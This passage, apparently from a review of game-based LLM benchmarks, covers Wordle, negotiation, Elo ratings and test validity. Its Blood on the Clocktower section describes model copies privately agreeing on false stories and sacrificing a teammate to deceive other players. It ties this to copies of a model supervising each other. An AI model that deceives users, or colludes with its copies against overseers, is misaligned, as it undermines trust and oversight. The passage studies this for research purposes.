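A guess that can't be right is not always a mistake. Repeating "alone" would waste a guess. "Angle" can't win, although it looks close to the answer, because it contains the N that the player has just ruled out. "Stump" can't win either, but it guarantees a win on the third guess because each of the five possible answers would give it different colours. "Ample" also leads to an average of three guesses in total, but the player might finish in two or need four.

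### What GPT-4 did with letters and clues

In 2023, GPT-4 scored 3.67 for quality in plain Wordle. It scored 49.67 when the game master first gave it a crossword clue for the word, and 49.11 when a second copy of GPT-4 also commented on each guess before the guess counted.

These scores exaggerate the difference, because an episode earns 100 points divided by the number of guesses. Xiao and Yang (2024), in *LLMs May Not Be Human-Level Players, But They Can Be Testers*, describe a near-optimal Wordle program that needs 3.55 guesses on average. It would score only about 30 in the plain game, whereas a player with a clue can win on the first guess and score 100. The win rates are easier to compare. GPT-4 won 23% of its 30 plain games, 73% with a clue, and 80% with a clue and a critic. (The 23% may come from a slightly different run. Seven wins would give a score of at least 3.89, and the published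 mean and standard deviation fit five.)

The difference is still large, and most of it seems to come from word knowledge. For the 22 games that GPT-4 won with a clue, the mean and standard deviation fit only if it won 11 on the first guess, before it had any letter feedback, so half of its wins came from the clue alone. The critic added two wins but did not make GPT-4 faster, which is perhaps unsurprising because the critic had the same knowledge as the player.

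Weaker models often played as if there were no feedback. Most of them opened every plain game with "apple", the example word in the prompt. GPT-3.5 almost always played "hello" and then "world". In one game with the target "model", the colours for these two guesses left only a few common words possible, such as "model", "yodel" and "lodge". GPT-3.5 then guessed "swirl", which contains two letters that the feedback had just ruled out and lacks three that it had shown were in the target.

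The prompt also asked for an explanation of each guess. Chalamalasetti and colleagues checked these for the common target words, leaving out first guesses:

| | Feedback misread | Feedback read correctly, wrong conclusion | Good guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (50 guesses) | 52% | 46% | 2% |
| GPT-4 (47 guesses) | 4% | 70% | 26% |

GPT-4 could nearly always restate what the colours meant, but it had trouble finding a word that satisfied all of them at once, including those from earlier turns. Its written explanations may not match how it actually chose its guesses, but the game records show that the guesses were poor.

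### Reasoning models and Wordle

Xiao and Yang tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 529 Wordle puzzles in 2024, with up to 12 guesses per puzzle. The average ranged from 5.12 to 9.35 guesses depending on the model and the prompt, compared with 3.97 for human players. Asking a model to reason step by step before guessing helped a lot.

Newer models do this without being asked, and they have mostly solved the game. Snorkel AI's *SnorkelWordle* tested models on 100 rare words with the usual six guesses. GPT-5 found 94% of them, o3 92.9% and Gemini 3 Pro 91%. Models without this kind of reasoning did much worse, with 62% for GPT-4.1 and 10.2% for Llama 3.3 70B. Kimi K2 solved 54%, and its reasoning version, Kimi K2 Thinking, solved 85%. Snorkel AI has since archived the test, and its list ends with models from late 2025. Win rates on plain Wordle no longer distinguish the best models, though the number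 of guesses they need might.

### Weak planning or hidden letters

A guess like "swirl" may come from the way models receive words rather than from their planning. Models receive words as tokens, which can contain several letters. *WORDLE Arena for LLMs*, a website on which models play the daily puzzle, gives the example of "mogul", which might reach a model as the two tokens "mog" and "ul". A model that hasn't learned which letters these tokens stand for could have a sensible plan and still break its own rules when it picks a word.

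There is good evidence that models have this problem. *Enhancing LLM Character-Level Manipulation via Divide and Conquer* (2025) found that small open models had trouble telling whether a given letter occurs in a word, a skill Wordle requires. When asked to insert an "a" after every "e" in "intelligence", GPT-4o also answered incorrectly, with "intellaigenca". In *Strategic Insights in Human and Large Language Model Tactics* (2024), no model found even the first word when the feedback was only five coloured squares, which the model had to match to the letters itself. *Say Anything but This* (2026) argues that tokenisation contributes to reasoning failures more generally.

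However, giving a model separate letters doesn't necessarily help. *LLM The Genius Paradox* (2024) forced models to read words as single-letter tokens, and the models were no better at counting the letters. *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* (2026) offers a possible reason. It found that models given a word as single characters put it back together internally, so the letters may not stay separate for long.

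*Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (Tuck and Verma, 2025) points to a third explanation. Tuck and Verma used the *New York Times* Spelling Bee, in which players form as many words as they can from seven letters, one of which must appear in every word. They ran Qwen3, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5-mini in 39 configurations on 58 puzzles. No final answer contained a letter from outside the seven, so the models could respect a ban on letters. But GPT-5-mini found only 68% of the valid words at its best setting, and the largest Qwen model found 23%. The models missed "data", a word they obviously know, about 94% of the time. Among the Qwen models, the number of tokens in a word did not help predict misses after Tuck and Verma controlled for word length (a partial correlation of −0.004).

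These models had trouble recalling words by their spelling. Wordle requires the same skill, because a player who knows that the answer looks like A _ _ L E still has to think of "ample". In its explanations from 2023, GPT-4 read the colours correctly and then chose words that didn't match them. Trouble recalling words by their spelling could explain this, but so could not knowing how its own guesses are spelled.

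*WORDLE Arena for LLMs* attributes the success of reasoning models to spelling out words and checking one letter at a time, which makes up for tokenisation hiding the individual letters. But a model that reasons at length can also list the remaining candidates and compare possible guesses, so this success doesn't show whether the models are better at handling letters, at choosing guesses, or both.

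A better test is a guessing game in which spelling doesn't matter. McDonald and Emami (2026), in *WordPolo*, replaced the coloured letters with feedback on meaning. The player has 100 guesses to find a noun, and each guess gets a rank from 1 (the target) to 317,756 (the word furthest from it in meaning). The ranks come from GloVe, an older method that represents words as points in space according to the company they keep. These are the results on 50 puzzles:

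| Player | Solved |
|---|---|
| o4-mini | 62% |
| Simple search program | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 42% |
| Qwen3 without reasoning | 36% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 16% |
| Qwen3 with reasoning | 12% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 6% |

The search program averages its five best guesses, giving the closest ones more weight, and tries the nearest unused word to that average. The comparison is a little unfair to the models, because the program works in the same GloVe space that produces the ranks. Still, several models clearly searched badly. Qwen3 with reasoning improved for about 20 guesses in the puzzles it failed to solve, then got stuck near rank 6,000. In one game with the target "teacher", GPT-4.1 reached rank 31 early with "child" but later moved further away, guessing "care" (rank 356) and "relationship" (rank 1,024).

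Some of these failures had causes other than search. McDonald and Emami found that Qwen3 often reached its length limit while reasoning and never produced a guess, and that both Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 broke formatting rules. Tokenisation probably explains a good part of why Wordle scores were low in 2023, but it can't explain why a model stops making progress in a game that doesn't involve letters.

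### A benchmark of 474 games

The largest test of this kind, from *Evaluating Interactive Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Fan, Han and colleagues, 2026), consists of 474 small games in which the program hides a set, a sequence, a tree or a graph (a network of connected points) instead of a word. The model gets the rules, asks questions in a fixed format and decides when to submit an answer. In the simplest example, the program hides a number from 1 to 4, and the model may ask whether it is odd, whether it is greater than 2, or whether it equals a particular number. The first two questions together always identify the number. Asking "is it 3?" finds it in one question one time in four but otherwise leaves three possibilities.

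Each game has five levels with increasingly large sets of possible answers, which makes 2,370 instances. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 81% at the first level and 68% at the fifth, while Qwen3-max fell from 59% to 32%. The averages over all levels were:

| Model | Solved | Turns per solved game |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74.2% | 6.8 |
| Claude 4.5 | 73.6% | 12.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65.5% | 6.9 |
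| GPT-5.4 | 49.2% | 7.9 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 45.5% | 13.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 44.1% | 7.4 |
| Qwen3-max | 43.7% | 10.1 |

GPT-5.4 solved fewer than half of these games, although its English clemscore in the same year was 91.8. The solve rates are low partly because Fan and colleagues removed games that models solved more than 90% or less than 10% of the time in a first round of tests, so the ranking is more informative than the percentages.

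Fan and colleagues then changed the conditions for four of the models. In one test, they put the full transcript of a different game before the new one to see whether the old information would interfere. In another, they added irrelevant text to the rules and replies. In a third, the program gave a false answer to the model's second question and corrected it on the next turn. The table gives the percentage of games solved.

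| Model | Normal | After an earlier game | With irrelevant text | After a corrected false answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74.2 | 77.5 | 70.3 | 57.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 49.2 | 49.7 | 42.8 | 36.7 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 45.5 | 45.8 | 44.2 | 40.2 |
| Qwen3-max | 43.7 | 44.4 | 40.3 | 36.0 |

The earlier game did no harm. It may have helped Gemini by showing the answer format in use, since Gemini made 316 formatting errors in the benchmark but ran out of turns only once.

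The corrected answer hurt performance much more. A player who keeps a list of possibilities has to put back the ones that the false answer removed, and Fan and colleagues conclude that models often fail to do this. This is plausible, but the drop was largest for Gemini and GPT-5.4, which use the fewest turns. If the correction arrives only with the reply to the next question, a model that submits its answer immediately never receives it, so some of the losses may come from submitting too early.

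To help separate asking good questions from using the answers, Fan and colleagues also gave the models the answers to every permitted question at the start. GPT-5.4's success rate rose only from 49% to 55%, and Gemini's fell from 74% to 71%. Poor questions therefore can't be the main reason the models failed, unless the amount of information caused new failures. The models were also bad at judging which facts they needed. When asked to remove the unnecessary ones, Gemini discarded 83% of them, and its success rate with the remainder was 49%.

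### Looking for evidence against a guess

A player can also ask questions that are unlikely to prove its guess wrong. The psychologist Peter Wason studied this in 1960 by telling people that the numbers 2-4-6 followed a hidden rule. They could propose other triples and learn whether these followed it too. Many people suspected something like "even numbers going up by two" and tried triples like 8-10-12. The real rule was any three increasing numbers, so these all got a yes. A single triple that breaks the suspected rule, such as 1-5-20, would also have gotten a yes and exposed the mistake.

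Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Falsify*, turned this into a game for language models, with 80 episodes and a variety of rules. The model alternates between stating its current guess and proposing a triple, for up to 45 turns of each. A program checks whether each triple is compatible with the model's own guess. If $I_e$ and $C_e$ are the numbers of incompatible and compatible triples in episode $e$, up to the first correct guess, the measure of confirmation bias is

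$$\text{I:C} = \frac{\sum_e I_e}{\sum_e C_e}.$$

A low ratio means the model mostly looked for confirmation. All eleven models had a ratio below 1 under the basic prompt, from 0.14 to 0.72. (Three Qwen3 models count twice, with and without their thinking mode.) At 0.14, a model proposes about seven triples that fit its guess for every one that doesn't.

Jhaveri and colleagues tried two remedies that psychologists had developed for people. "Think in opposites" tells the model to take a property of its last triple and propose one with the opposite property. "Dual goal" asks it to find two rules, called DAX and MED, one of which covers everything the other excludes. The reply to a triple is then "DAX" or "MED" instead of yes or no, so neither answer looks like a failure. Here are the results for some of the models, with the I:C ratio in brackets:

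| Model | Basic prompt | Think in opposites | Dual goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, thinking | 73% (0.66) | 78% (0.75) | 78% (0.77) |
| QwQ-32B, thinking | 50% (0.36) | 59% (0.37) | 58% (0.81) |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking | 41% (0.14) | 61% (0.54) | 60% (0.77) |
| Qwen3-32B, not thinking | 33% (0.50) | 36% (0.63) | 10% (0.46) |
| GPT-4o, not thinking | 11% (0.25) | 16% (0.17) | 14% (0.34) |

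Jhaveri and colleagues report that the remedies raised the average success rate from 42% to 56%, but those figures match only the six thinking models. For the other five, thinking in opposites raised the rate from 19% to 25%, while the dual goal lowered it to 13%, perhaps because it is hard to keep two rules consistent without room to reason.

Models with a higher ratio tended to succeed more often, but confirmation bias doesn't fully explain the results. Qwen3-32B solved more games with thinking than without, even though it tried to refute its own guesses far less often. QwQ-32B improved by nine points with the opposites prompt while its ratio hardly changed, so the prompt may also help by making the triples more varied.

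Testing compatible examples is not always a bias, because a compatible triple can get a no and refute the guess if the real rule is narrower. Jhaveri and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that their hidden rules are generally broad, which makes incompatible triples more useful. A player doesn't know in advance that the rules are broad, so some of what they measured as bias may be a reasonable strategy that works poorly for these rules.

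## What negotiation and hidden-role games show about strategy

The target word in Wordle stays the same whatever the player guesses, but in a negotiation or a game of Werewolf, the opponent reacts and often gains when the player does badly. A good move in these games therefore has to account for what the opponent believes, wants and will probably do, while the opponent makes the same calculations about the player.

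Scores also become harder to interpret. A model's solve rate in Wordle depends on the model and the word list, but its win rate in poker also depends on its opponents, so a weak model can win most of its games if the other players are weaker.

### What makes a negotiation hard

Davidson, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Language Model Agency Through Negotiations*, had language models from 2023 negotiate a rental agreement with one or two open issues, such as the monthly rent. Each player has a private table of how much each possible outcome is worth to it. The players take turns for up to ten rounds, writing a private note and then a public message each time. If they leave any issue open, both score zero.

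How hard a negotiation is depends on the kind of issue. A team mostly from EPFL, a Swiss university, explains this with two friends ordering a pizza. Sharing out the slices is a *distributive* issue, because one friend's gain is the other's loss. The amount of cheese is a *compatible* issue if both friends like cheese, so they only have to notice that they agree.

With two issues, a player's payoff is a weighted sum,

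$$U = w_1 u_1 + w_2 u_2,$$

where $u_i$ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well the player did on issue $i$, and the weights add up to 1. Suppose the friends disagree about both the slices and the crust. One cares mostly about slices (weights 0.75 and 0.25) and the other mostly about the crust (0.25 and 0.75). If they split both issues down the middle, each gets 0.5. If each friend wins completely on the issue that matters more to them, both get 0.75. Davidson and colleagues call games with such opportunities *integrative*. To find the better deal, a player has to infer the other's priorities from its offers, and the other player may have good reasons to hide them.

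These are the self-play results for five models:

| Model | Deals, one compatible issue | Payoff per deal | Deals, two integrative issues | Payoff per deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 58% | 0.99 | 5% | 0.52 |
| GPT-3.5 | 69% | 0.78 | 35% | 0.55 |
| Claude 2 | 75% | 0.61 | 68% | 0.53 |
| Command (Cohere) | 60% | 0.78 | 35% | 0.56 |
| Chat-bison (Google) | 46% | 0.92 | 19% | 0.52 |

On a compatible issue, both players want the same thing and can each get 1. GPT-4 nearly always got 1 when it reached a deal, while Claude 2 averaged only 0.61, as if it had haggled anyway. On two integrative issues, no model got much more than the 0.5 that an even split would give. Most models did benefit from cooperating, as EPFL's summary says, but only by a few hundredths of a point, and Davidson and colleagues conclude that cooperative bargaining was the hardest part.

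These results are now dated. Meta's Llama 2 models failed to reach a single agreement in ten attempts at the simplest game and were not tested further. GPT-4's averages come from only about 15 runs per game because it was so expensive to run.

### Why GPT-4 earned less than GPT-3.5

In cross-play, GPT-4 earned less than GPT-3.5 in three of the four groups of games. The total payoff is the share of negotiations that end in a deal multiplied by the average payoff per deal. For cooperative games with one issue, this gives

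$$\text{GPT-4: } 0.50 \times 0.87 \approx 0.43, \qquad \text{GPT-3.5: } 0.65 \times 0.80 = 0.52.$$

GPT-4 made better deals but fewer of them. It may often have run out of rounds, since in self-play it used an average of 9.6 of the ten available, compared with 6.3 for GPT-3.5.

That explanation doesn't account for every result. In competitive games with one issue, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 reached deals about equally often, but GPT-4 got 0.46 per deal and GPT-3.5 got 0.61, so GPT-4 was the worse bargainer there. With two competitive issues, GPT-4 was slightly ahead of GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 did best, so describing GPT-3.5 as leading "almost every category" slightly overstates its results.

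Several models performed differently in self-play than against other models. Claude 2 reached a deal in 61% of negotiations with itself but only 50% of those with others, while Chat-bison reached a deal in 19% of negotiations with itself and 43% of those with others. In self-play, a model that gives in easily looks like a good negotiator because its partner gives in just as easily.

Davidson and colleagues also suggest that strong models could teach weaker ones, because the weaker models seemed to follow instructions better in cross-play. Claude 2 kept its messages within the word limit 9% of the time in self-play and 41% in cross-play, while GPT-4 fell from 100% to 81%. But averaging each model's self-play rate with its opponents' self-play rates gives about 44% for Claude 2 and 79% for GPT-4. The published cross-play rates are close to what would be expected if they covered both players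 in each game and no model changed its behaviour.

### Playing against a search program

An opponent that never changes avoids some of these problems. Duan, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *GTBench*, had models play ten games from game theory, most of them against a program that uses Monte Carlo tree search. Before each move, this program simulates 1,000 continuations and prefers the moves that turned out well. They measured the result as

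$$\text{NRA} = \frac{S_{\text{model}} - S_{\text{opponent}}}{S_{\text{model}} + S_{\text{opponent}}},$$

where $S$ is the total score over 50 matches. It runs from −1 (the model scored nothing) to 1, and 0 means the players were equal.

Every model scored about −1 in Tic-Tac-Toe, Connect-4, Breakthrough and Nim, which involve no chance or hidden information. In most of the games with chance or hidden information, the models scored near 0, and GPT-4 beat the program at Kuhn Poker. Duan and colleagues conclude that language models are competitive in such games.

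Players with equal scores may reason equally well, but luck also pulls everyone's score towards 0. Two players betting on coin tosses would come out equal too, however badly one of them reasoned. Better evidence about reasoning comes from 157 turns of GPT-4 playing against conventional programs, which Duan and colleagues checked by hand. In 45% of its errors, GPT-4 had a sensible plan and then made a move that didn't fit it. In another 33%, it missed that the game was about to be won or lost.

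### A conspiracy in *Blood on the Clocktower*

In hidden-role games, players have teammates as well as opponents. In *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win* (November 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel described a test based on *Blood on the Clocktower*, a more elaborate relative of Werewolf. Each player is on the good team or the evil team, and only the evil players know who is on which. Each night the Demon, who leads the evil team, kills someone. Each day the players discuss what they know and vote on whom to execute. The good team wins if it executes the Demon in time. Each player's character also has a special power, and many of these powers reveal information.

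Patel ran 386 games, which cost about $20,000 in usage fees. In each game, copies of one model played all the good roles and copies of another played all the evil ones. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, ranked first, about 430 Elo points ahead of Claude Opus 4.6, released that February.

One game, with GPT-6 Astra as the evil team and Claude Opus 5.5 as the good team, went like this:

1. The Demon, named Harper in this game, claimed to be the Investigator, a good character who gets hints about who is evil.
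2. An evil teammate, Alex, whose power would keep working after death, privately suggested that Harper accuse him. "I'm expendable," he wrote. He pointed out that the Undertaker, a good character who learns the identity of executed players, might then back Harper up.
3. Harper accused Alex, and the good players executed him.
4. The real Undertaker announced that Alex had indeed been evil, so Harper's information must have been genuine.
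5. Harper became the most trusted player at the table, survived to the end, and the evil team won.

The Undertaker's report was true, and the good players drew a reasonable conclusion from it. Alex's plan worked because Alex anticipated what another player would learn and how everyone else would interpret it. The good players overlooked that an evil team might sacrifice one of its own.

In another game, Opus 5.5 played evil against Opus 4.6. The good team had correctly identified the Demon, but an evil player had a power that would make her the new Demon if he died. She joined the calls to execute him and proposed that, if the game continued afterwards, the town should execute a player who claimed to be the Saint, a character whose execution makes the good team lose. She knew her power would keep the game going, but the Saint did not and called the proposal a fair deal.

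Patel takes the rating gap as a sign that models became much better at coordination and strategic reasoning within a few months, though he also sees limits in their long-term strategy and reasoning in these games. He chose these two games because they impressed him, so they show what the models can do but not how often they do it. Each team also consisted of copies of the same model, which may follow each other's plans more easily than different models would.

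### What 430 Elo points mean

Most of these rankings use the *Bradley–Terry model*, which gives every player $i$ a strength $\gamma_i > 0$ and assumes that

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{\gamma_A}{\gamma_A + \gamma_B}.$$

A fitting program looks for the strengths that make the observed results most likely. The *Elo scale*, which Arpad Elo devised for chess, expresses the same strengths in points, $R = 400 \log_{10} \gamma$, so that only the difference between two ratings matters:

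$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(R_A - R_B)/400}}.$$

For a gap of 430 points, $10^{-430/400} \approx 0.084$, and $1/1.084 \approx 0.92$. GPT-6 Astra should therefore win about 92% of its games against Opus 4.6. (Chess federations keep updating a player's rating as new results come in, because people improve or decline. A fixed version of a language model doesn't change, so it makes more sense to fit all its results at once.)

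Clocktower Radio, a separate leaderboard for the same game, reports a margin of error of about 100 points either way for models with around 30 matches. If Patel's margins are similar, a gap of 430 points is too large to be explained by the margin of error, but one of 50 would mean very little.

A gap also depends heavily on the game. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) rated 39 models on ten games in November 2026, including the two that Patel compared. The games run on Game Arena, a platform from Google DeepMind and Kaggle. They include Word Association, which resembles Codenames, and Bargaining, in which two players divide books, hats and basketballs without knowing how much the other values each item. The table combines the published ratings with Patel's result. The last column is calculated from the formula and counts a draw as half a win.

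| Game | GPT-6 Astra's lead over Claude Opus 4.6 | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1,386 | over 99.9% |
| Blood on the Clocktower | 430 | 92% |
| Word Association | 199 | 76% |
| Poker | 88 | 62% |
| Bargaining | 73 | 60% |
| All ten Game Arena games | 166 | 72% |

The two models may differ considerably in strategic skill even though the leads in poker and bargaining are small. Luck decides many hands of poker, and a negotiation lasts only about four turns per player, so even a clearly better player can't win nearly every time. The best and worst of the 39 models at bargaining are only 317 points apart, compared with 1,648 in chess.

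Converting bargaining results into wins, draws and losses for a rating system also discards information. If the player with the higher payoff wins, which seems the natural rule, a deal worth 9 to one player and 10 to the other counts the same as a deal worth 1 and 10. Refusing either deal would count as a draw at zero, which would be better for the losing player's rating than accepting. The rating would then not reflect the cooperative gains that Davidson and colleagues were looking for.

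### When A beats B, B beats C and C beats A

The Bradley–Terry model assumes that strength is a single quantity. Suppose A beats B in 75% of their games, and B beats C in 75% of theirs. Each result implies a rating gap of about 191 points, so Bradley–Terry predicts that A will beat C in 90% of games. If C instead beats A in 75%, as in a softer version of rock-paper-scissors, no set of ratings can fit all three results. If every pair plays the same number of games, each player wins half of its games, so the best fit rates all three equally. That fit predicts 50% for every pairing, which is off by 25 percentage points each time. A leaderboard based on these ratings would not show that the results depend on who plays whom.

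In *Game Arena*, Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues (2026) had ten models play 900,000 hands of poker. GPT-5 mini lost far more money than any other model, yet it won 65% of its matches against Gemini 3 Pro, which ranked two places higher. Grok 4 finished third by winnings but had a winning record against only three of its nine opponents. It owed its place to large wins against a few models, including GPT-5 mini, which it beat in 90% of their matches.

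The same problem arises when a rating covers several games. Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest overall rating of the 39 models Plomecka and colleagues tested, but it came last in Dots and Boxes.

In hidden-role games, a single rating can also combine two skills. Clocktower Radio rates Kimi K2.6 and MiMo-V2.5-Pro almost equally, at 1747 and 1743. Kimi wins 76% of its games on the good team and 74% on the evil team, while MiMo wins 88% and 58%. They have played 34 and 26 matches, respectively, so some of this difference could be chance, but someone looking for a model that spots liars well would still want to know about it.

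A plain win rate in Werewolf would partly reflect how often a model drew an easy role or good teammates, so Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues estimated each model's contribution to its team separately for each role. Their version has two werewolves, a seer who can learn other players' identities, a doctor who can protect someone, and four ordinary villagers. Over 31,472 games, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash helped their team in every role. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast hurt theirs when they played the seer, and Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues suggest that these models had trouble sharing what they knew without attracting suspicion. A player that gives an unreadable answer loses only its turn, which avoids the early endings that distorted Secret Mafia in the MINDGAMES competition.

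### Deciding which games are worth playing

Thirty-nine models make 741 pairs, and Plomecka and colleagues allowed 40 episodes per pair in most games and 200 in poker. Many of those episodes would be a waste of money, because if one model has won its first ten chess games against another, the next thirty will hardly change the ranking.

Their scheduler, whose developers include the game theory researcher Marc Lanctot, therefore keeps checking which pairs are still undecided. It first fits a Bradley–Terry model to the results so far. For each pair, it then divides the estimated difference in strength $d$ by its uncertainty $\sqrt{V}$ and converts the result into a confidence

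$$q = \Phi\!\left(\frac{|d|}{\sqrt{V}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. At $q = 0.5$ the order of the two models is a coin toss, and at $q = 1$ it is certain. Results against shared opponents reduce $V$, so the scheduler can become confident about a pair that has hardly played.

Up to $q = 0.95$, the pair keeps its full target of $T$ episodes in each playing order. Above that, the target shrinks to

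$$T_{\text{eff}} = \left\lfloor (1 - x^3)\,T \right\rfloor, \qquad x = \frac{q - 0.95}{0.05}.$$

In poker, $T$ is 100. If the scheduler is 98% confident, then $x = 0.6$ and the target falls to 78. If the pair has already played 60 episodes in that order, the scheduler requests 18 more. If later results make the order less certain, the target rises again.

Plomecka and colleagues needed 147,015 episodes instead of 384,200, a saving of 61.7%, and spent $1.44 million instead of $3.81 million. Pairs within 40 points used almost all of their allowance, while pairs at least 500 points apart used about 15%. In the two team games, the scheduler mistakenly counted each episode as four results, so its confidence estimates rose too quickly. The saving in the other eight games was 61.9%, so the overall figure hardly depends on this error.

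Plomecka and colleagues tested whether the scheduler could save games without changing the ranking much. They replayed it on an earlier chess tournament in which all 18 models had played each other in full. The scheduler used 24% of the games and put 1.1% of the pairs of models in a different order from the full tournament. Spreading the same number of games evenly put 2.1% in a different order. They have made this comparison only for chess, which is probably one of the easier cases because skill differences are large.

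The scheduler can also shift the ratings. In a simulation, Plomecka and colleagues removed one model at a time and let the scheduler add it back. The three strongest models ended up 61 to 71 points below their real overall ratings, because the scheduler stopped lopsided pairings almost immediately and mostly gave these models opponents with similar ratings. If a single number described a model's strength in all ten games, the choice of opponents would add noise but wouldn't push the rating in one direction.

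### Bluffing well and wanting to deceive

*Blood on the Clocktower* assigns some players to a team that can hardly win without lying, so a Demon who answers every question honestly lets its teammates down. A model that plays the Demon well has shown the ability to keep up a lie under questioning, but the game doesn't test whether the model is disposed to lie to a user who never proposed a game. People make the same distinction when they lend money to a friend who bluffs well at poker.

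Conversely, a disposition can look like a lack of skill. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, each player chooses between staying silent, which helps both, and testifying against the other. Duan and colleagues scored this game by *regret*, meaning how much more a player could have earned with a different strategy. GPT-4 had more regret than the much weaker CodeLlama-34b because it stayed silent more often. The researchers suggest that GPT-4's training on human preferences may have made it reluctant to testify. If so, the measure counted decency as bad strategy. Likewise, a model that refused to lie would do badly on the evil team in Patel's test, and its rating would look like a clumsy liar's.

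Designers can reduce this problem by stating the goal. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues told the poker players to maximise their expected winnings, because a model might otherwise reasonably protect its chips or try to be entertaining. In Werewolf, they told players to put the team's victory above their own survival. Instructions like these make the score a better measure of skill, but they also remove most of what the game could show about how a model behaves without a stated goal.

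Some games leave players a little more choice. In *So Long Sucker*, a test from January 2026, four models played 162 rounds of a game that John Nash and three colleagues designed in 1950, in which nobody can win without eventually betraying an ally. *So Long Sucker* treats the results as evidence about deception. One reader objected that a game can require betrayal without requiring lies, since players could openly agree on the odds that one will betray the other. If that is right, a model that lies in this game has chosen to lie. That is better evidence of its disposition than a lie by the Demon, but only slightly, because the game still rewards betrayal and all the players know it.

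Measuring a model's disposition takes a different kind of test. *A benchmark for measuring honesty in AI systems* presents MASK, more than 1,000 scenarios that check whether a model says what it believes, separately from whether its beliefs are correct. Larger models were not necessarily more honest. A Clocktower rating could not have shown this, because a larger model may win more games as the Demon without being any more or less inclined to lie elsewhere.

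### How far the results carry

The best reason to take these games seriously is that they show what models are able to do. Patel's games show that several copies of some 2026 models can, at least sometimes, agree on a false story in private, keep it consistent under questioning and adapt it as new evidence comes in. One clear example is enough to establish that ability, even if nobody knows how often it happens. This matters for anyone who plans to have copies of a model supervise each other. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues add that Werewolf lets researchers study both manipulation and its detection without putting anyone at risk. Negotiation games are relevant for a more ordinary reason, which is that people may well ask models to negotiate for them.

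Game results are least convincing as evidence of general strategic ability. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues describe the skills in their games as directly applicable to financial strategy, supply chains and disaster response, but their own results make this hard to believe. Gemini 3 Pro came first in chess and was one of the two best models in Werewolf, but it finished eighth of ten in poker and lost money. If success at one game predicts success at another so poorly, it is probably an even worse predictor of how well a model would manage a supply chain.

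Duan and colleagues raise another objection to games that consist mostly of talk, which is that a model might get by on fluent language without much concrete reasoning. This matters less to someone worried about persuasion, since a fluent argument can deceive other players even if there is little reasoning behind it. But the players in these games were other language models, some of them copies of one another. A story that convinced a team whose members were all copies of Claude Opus 5.5 may have worked because of a blind spot they share. Experienced human players might have asked Harper why the evil team was so quick to let Alex die.

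## Whether game scores measure the abilities they are named for

A high Taboo score shows that a model is good at Taboo, but people who publish such scores usually want to conclude something broader, for example that the model understands language or can work towards a goal. Whether that conclusion holds depends on the test's *construct validity*, which is how well it measures the ability its makers claim it measures. Psychologists developed the idea for traits that cannot be observed directly, such as intelligence or personality, and they support claims of validity with several kinds of evidence.

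### Face, ecological and convergent validity

A test has *face validity* if it looks like a test of the right thing. Schlangen's example of a test without it is counting how often the letter "o" occurs in a text, which nobody would accept as a test of understanding. Taboo clearly has face validity, since it is hard to see how anyone could explain a word without knowing what it means. But intuition doesn't help when the results are odd. In 2023, for example, GPT-4 could dictate a grid of letters well enough for its partner to redraw it, but after telling a questioner a number, it denied that the questioner knew the number.

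*Ecological validity* is how closely a test resembles the situations in which people normally use the ability. A game about haggling over rent is fairly realistic. The reference game is less realistic, because in real life people who point things out to each other can usually see what the other is looking at and ask when something is unclear. Designers sometimes give up realism on purpose. Players who can't see each other have to put everything into words, which gives researchers more language to study but makes the conversation less natural.

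A test has *convergent validity* if its scores correlate with scores on other tests of the same ability. If Taboo and Codenames both test word knowledge, models that do well in one should do well in the other. Psychologists also look for *discriminant validity*, which means that a test's scores correlate less with scores on tests of other abilities. If Taboo scores correlated with arithmetic scores as strongly as with Codenames scores, Taboo would probably be measuring something more general than word knowledge.

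A language exam for people only has to measure a special kind of understanding, because examiners can assume the ordinary kind. Schlangen describes a student who takes a language exam for university admission, then walks out and needs only a three-word exchange with a friend to get on to the subject of drinks. A computer program lacks this background of ordinary understanding, so we learn less about it from the same score.

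### The argument from a game's design

Beyer and colleagues criticise most of the other game suites of 2023 and 2024 for relying on face validity. They say the makers of those suites assumed that their games were challenging and did not explain which aspect of an ability each one targets. The clembench designers connect each game with particular parts of Schlangen's model of understanding. They argue that a game is a valid test if one can show which part of the ability it challenges.

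The claims about what each game measures are specific enough to be proven wrong. If Taboo tests knowledge of words, rarer words should be harder, and they were. The reference game is supposed to test whether a model can describe a grid, but Claude 1.3 did well while giving the same description for most of its targets, so the game did not test that ability.

The designers can also misjudge what a game demands. The clembench project page groups Wordle with Taboo under knowledge of language and the world, and describes Wordle as a game of suggesting similar or related words. Wordle's feedback is about letters, though, and a player can use it without thinking about meaning. That category fits the version with a crossword clue much better than the plain game.

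Schlangen suggests a check that doesn't depend on analyzing the rules. In an earlier experiment, he and Brielen Madureira ran dialogue models on recorded conversations and tested whether the models' internal states contained information about what the speakers had established as shared knowledge. Researchers could do the same with a model playing private/shared. If it answered the game master's questions correctly but its internal states contained no information about what the partner knows, that would cast doubt on the designers' account of the game.

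### The standard for other benchmarks

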